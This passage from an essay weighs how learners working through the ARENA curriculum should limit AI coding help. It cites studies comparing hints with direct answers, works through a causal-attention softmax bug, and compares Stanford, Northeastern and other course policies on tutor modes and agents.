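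A quiz like this would probably make the delegation problem worse. People would do the from-scratch coding at home instead of in a room with a partner and a teacher, and at home the quickest way past a failing test is to ask an agent. Someone could then revise the concepts from flashcards and pass without having written any code. The author accepts that people might game the quiz but expects their research output to reveal this. It might, but only after they had taken up a place, and an agent can make a week's project look respectable.

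In a week-long sprint, nobody supplies the test, so learners have to decide what would count as a result and check whether the agent's code really produced it. The notebooks leave this skill out. ARENA already has a capstone week where people could practice it, and participants in its summer 2026 cohort asked for agentic coding workflows. Teaching those workflows in the capstone would leave the earlier exercises unchanged.

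### If only judgment is left

A more radical reply is that none of this coding will matter for much longer. If agents write the code, people need only the research judgment to choose a problem, design the experiments and interpret the results. On this view, writing a transformer by hand and taking lessons in supervising agents are both a waste of time.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of that judgment. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, eight in all, with at least two experts on each. Models and experts only described experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, implemented and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much of that computing time each side needed:

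$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

$C(s)$ is the chip time needed to reach $s$, the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach $s$ and the model took 20, then $m = 2$.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

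The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments, so this doesn't show that an expert with an assistant would do worse than the model. But it is evidence against the hope that humans would keep designing experiments while machines took over the coding.

Some of the work is still open to people. TasteVal supplies the problem and a clean, quick score, but researchers usually have to find both themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the submissions they classified, including the experts', contained a truly invented component, so invention wasn't a human advantage here.

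The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later threw out any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The statistics are simple. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and it has to exceed about

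$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With a $\sigma$ of half a percentage point, a one-point gain from one run of each version means very little. A course can teach this, and a learner who has watched their own model's score jump about between runs is more likely to remember it.

Choosing which problem to work on may remain a human task for longer, but it is hard to teach in five weeks. Anthropic limited its benchmark of safety research proposals to cases where experienced researchers tended to agree, and still estimated that a researcher would match the preferred answer only 77% of the time. A learner can't check that kind of judgment by running a test in a notebook.

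Employers also still want people for more than their judgment. Hume says that now that Claude writes so much of the code, Anthropic's performance engineers do tough debugging, systems design, and performance analysis, figure out how to verify that their systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. Most of that requires someone who can read the code and knows what it should do.

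## Which kinds of help should a learner turn off, and for which exercises?

A learner can turn off some kinds of AI help and keep others. For example, they could turn off inline completion but keep the chat window, or write the attention code themselves and have an agent draw the plots. The sensible choice depends on which part of the work each kind of help removes and whether the exercise is meant to teach that part.

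### One bug and three amounts of help

Take an invented illustration. A learner is implementing causal attention, in which no token may draw on later ones, for a text of two tokens. All the raw scores happen to be 0, so after masking the table is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows stand for queries and columns for keys, so the $-\infty$ stops the first token from drawing on the second. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by a total, and the learner has to decide whether that total runs over the keys or over the queries:

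$$A_{\text{keys}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{queries}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both results have the right shape and a zero in the masked position. In PyTorch, the usual library for this work, the code differs only in whether it uses `dim=-1` or `dim=-2`. But only the first table has rows that sum to 1. In the second table, the first token receives half of its own value, and the second token receives a mix of values with weights that sum to 1.5.

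The wrong version also leaks information from later tokens, despite the mask. Suppose the second token changes, and its score for the first token rises from 0 to $\ln 3$. The first column becomes 0.25 and 0.75, which halves the first token's output, even though that output shouldn't depend on the second token.

A learner working alone sees ARENA's test fail, shrinks the problem to two tokens, prints the weights and notices a row that sums to 0.5. They then have to work out what a row stands for. This gives them practice in choosing a small case, predicting the right answer and tracing a wrong one to its cause.

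A conceptual hint, such as "what should one query's weights add up to?", gives the learner the property to check, but they still have to print the table, find the wrong axis and fix it. If the assistant completes the function, the learner gets a passing test and a line containing `dim=-1`. They could change it to `dim=-2` to see what breaks, but they don't need to.

The four common kinds of help compare like this on the same line of code:

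| Kind of help | What the learner gets | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | The line, before they have thought about the axis | Accept or reject it |
| Request for code | A function, after they have described it | Read and check it |
| Request for explanation | What the rows and columns mean | Write, test and fix the line |
| Agent | A notebook in which every test passes | Decide whether to believe it |

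These are only tendencies. One learner can keep asking for "concepts" until the chat assistant has more or less given them the line of code, while another can study a finished function until they understand it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the kind of assistance a system offers from the thinking the learner does with it. Changing a setting directly controls only the kind of assistance.

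### Are hints really safer than answers?

The best evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

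Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with extra instructions. The instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group.

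Hints largely removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores, even though practice scores had more than doubled. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Tutor changed exam scores by −0.004, with a standard error of 0.013. The textbook group averaged 0.32, so the result is compatible with either a true loss of 9% or a true gain of 7%.

The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as hints. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time, so its users might have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think this was not the main cause of the students' exam losses, because the losses were not clearly larger on problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly. They conclude that students used it as a crutch. For ARENA, that risk matters more than wrong answers, because a current model will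 seldom get a standard exercise wrong.

Students noticed little of this. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Learners could easily choose badly if they decide which help to allow by how much they feel they are learning.

Adults who ask AI for answers also do worse later, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In their second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of those three, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for a control group without AI. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems than those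 who had asked for hints (13% against 5%).

The participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so the differences in their scores may partly reflect who chose each use. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. They had practised in much the same way as that group, so their lead probably reflects who they were, or luck. It is as large as the gap between hints and answers. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

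Explanations may improve learning as well as avoid harming it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with AI. According to Fan, AI access raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations. These students too had chosen how to use the tool, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. Essay writing also has no close equivalent to a failing software test, so the result may not apply to coding.

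### Turning an assistant into a tutor

GitHub recommends a similar division to beginners. In *Can Copilot help me learn to code?*, it has learners first turn off inline suggestions, so that they write more of the code themselves. They then add a file of standing instructions for Copilot's chat assistant to act as a tutor, explain concepts, withhold solutions, and provide no code snippets even if they ask how to implement something. GitHub suggests that they use Copilot as a coding assistant only once they are experienced.

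Both files sit inside a project's folder. A learner can therefore keep them in the ARENA exercises and have ordinary Copilot everywhere else.

For ARENA, the rule against snippets is probably too strict. Someone who understands which two dimensions to multiply but has forgotten the notation gains little from searching for it. The spring 2026 rules for Stanford CS336, where students build a language model from scratch, allow students to ask a language model low-level programming questions and high-level conceptual ones, but not to use one to solve the problem itself. The staff also strongly encourage students to disable AI autocomplete, which they have found "makes it much harder to engage deeply with the content".

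That is useful testimony from people who teach nearly the same exercises as ARENA, and it is most of the evidence against inline completion in particular. The trials of Trio, the tic-tac-toe game, school mathematics and fractions all tested chat assistants or agents. The case for turning off inline completion before other kinds of help therefore rests on teachers' experience and on the argument that completion supplies the answer too early.

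The Stanford staff have tried to apply the same rule to agents. They put a file called CLAUDE.md in the assignment repositories, and Claude Code loads it automatically (AI Beat, 2026). In the file, *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026), they ask agents to explain, guide and give feedback instead of completing the work. Anyone studying alone can write a similar file.

Ready-made learning modes need less setup, but they don't all suit this kind of exercise. In Claude Code's Learning style, Claude writes the routine code, leaves a few lines wherever there is a real design decision, and waits for the user to write them. Anthropic's examples of such decisions are error handling, data structures, and business logic with more than one valid approach. Attention has one right answer, so Claude might well treat it as routine and write it, leaving the learner to choose how to store the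 results.

The ordinary Claude app also has a learning mode, which users can turn off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Users can also turn off ChatGPT's study mode at any time, which offers guiding questions and hints. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the mode runs on written instructions to the model and may behave inconsistently. Anthropic likewise warns that nothing enforces its Learning style.

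OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using Google and YouTube with AI features off, with no clear difference in neuroscience. The test didn't compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a learner already using ChatGPT would learn more by switching study mode on.

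### Important exercises and routine ones

In 2025, someone who had just finished ARENA in person advised people working through it alone to avoid the solution for very important exercises, such as implementing attention, unless they are really stuck. They should then work out what information they lack, take only that piece from the solution, and do the rest themselves. In the softmax example, the piece might be "the weights sum to 1 over the keys", and the learner would still have to find the right argument.

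Other steps are worth knowing but contain no interesting idea, and the guide's example is logging to Weights & Biases, a service that records and plots measurements during training. For these steps, the author thinks it is fine to look at the solution and remember how it goes. A commenter would go further and have a language model add the logging. The learner would highlight the training loop in Cursor, ask it to log loss and accuracy to the service, and then look over the result.

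The commenter is probably right. A learner who gets a logging call such as `wandb.log({"loss": loss})` wrong has usually misspelled a name or passed the wrong type. Fixing that mistake teaches them about the logging library, while fixing the softmax teaches them what attention computes.

Choosing what to log is less routine. If the learner wants accuracy on new data but the assistant plots accuracy on the training data, the curve may look excellent even when the model does poorly on new data. The learner should choose what to log and compare at least one plotted value with a number they have printed.

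Beginners who can't tell which exercises are worthwhile can follow the guide's advice to use ARENA's importance ratings and mostly ignore its difficulty ratings. A hard exercise can still be worth doing alone if it is important. The author rates building a transformer as very important, but thinks a learner could skip implementing backpropagation and treat it as a black box, though it matters conceptually. These are the opinions of one person who was already familiar with much of the theory and had not tried studying alone.

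### Where universities draw the line

UNC Asheville's *System Configuration*, a 2026 policy, requires students on one programming course to turn off all AI completion and code generation for assignments. Accepting a few suggestions by accident counts as a violation. Students may still use AI to look up syntax or concepts, as long as they write all the code themselves.

Northeastern University's *Policy on use of AI* becomes less strict for later projects. In class activities and the first two individual projects, students may not use assistants to write code or answer questions about their own code, but may use them to look things up as they would on Google. In the third individual project and the team project, they may use assistants under rules that the teachers call a draft. Students must be able to explain everything they submit, and staff may interview them about it.

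On early work, both universities would let a student with the softmax bug ask permitted tools what softmax does, but Northeastern wouldn't let the student ask why their own table was wrong. Northeastern's rule protects debugging practice, but it would be harsh for someone with no teacher to ask.

A networking course at Brigham Young University has nearly the opposite rule from Stanford's. Students may use Copilot's autocomplete but may not paste in code or have an agent write it. This prevents the largest kinds of delegation, but when the whole point of an exercise is to work out one line of code, autocomplete can still write that line for the student.

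In 2025, the teachers of another course at Northeastern University, on building systems around language models, marked the parts of each assignment where students could use a language model and told them to turn Copilot off for the rest. They wanted students to learn to write code with a model without letting it do everything. ARENA could mark its exercises the same way, and its importance ratings would be a natural starting point.

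### Experienced engineers, solo learners and capstones

An engineer who has written Python for ten years may still be new to implementing attention. Fan treats a professional who is learning an unfamiliar library as a learner in that area, whatever their other skills. An experienced engineer on ARENA can reasonably let the assistant write data loading, plotting and other code they could already write themselves, while leaving it off for their first transformer. If they have built a transformer before, they can write attention once without help to check that they still can, then let an agent do the later repetitions.

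Experienced learners may get more out of hints than beginners do. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) examined a tool that gave programming students hints about planning, debugging and optimizing their code. Only the stronger students did significantly better when they used hints. Weaker students who asked for optimization hints tended to do worse on easier questions, mostly because they were trying to use those hints for debugging. These results are correlations, and they cover how students did on the problem they were working on, not what they could do later without hints.

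A strict ban is hardest on solo learners, who the self-study guide warns will get stuck more often and for longer. For them, a chat assistant that can see the failing code is a fair substitute for a teaching assistant, provided they have tried the exercise first. In the mathematics experiment in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), AI help worked mainly by making students more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. Its benefits on a delayed test were much less certain.

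The University of San Francisco's *Claude Code Resources* gives students instructions that make Claude Code answer requests for code with guiding questions. A solo learner could use the same instructions, but questions alone may not be enough. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students who received direct advice. That result is about revising rather than learning, but a beginner who can't answer a guiding question is no better off for being asked it.

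In that case, the learner can ask for a more direct hint, such as which line to inspect, and then take the missing piece from ARENA's published solution. Using the published solution is usually better than asking a model for the function, because ARENA has tested it and the learner can stop reading after one line.

A capstone project should produce a result that other people can trust, and most of the code is only a means to that end. Agents make sense here on terms like those of Northeastern's team project: the learner decides what to test, reviews the code as it arrives and can explain any part of it. Claude Code's Learning style also fits better here than in the notebooks, because a project has real design decisions for the learner to make. The exception is any part the project depends on that the learner has never understood. For example, someone who skipped the reinforcement learning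 week but needs PPO for their capstone should write a small version by hand before an agent writes the large one.
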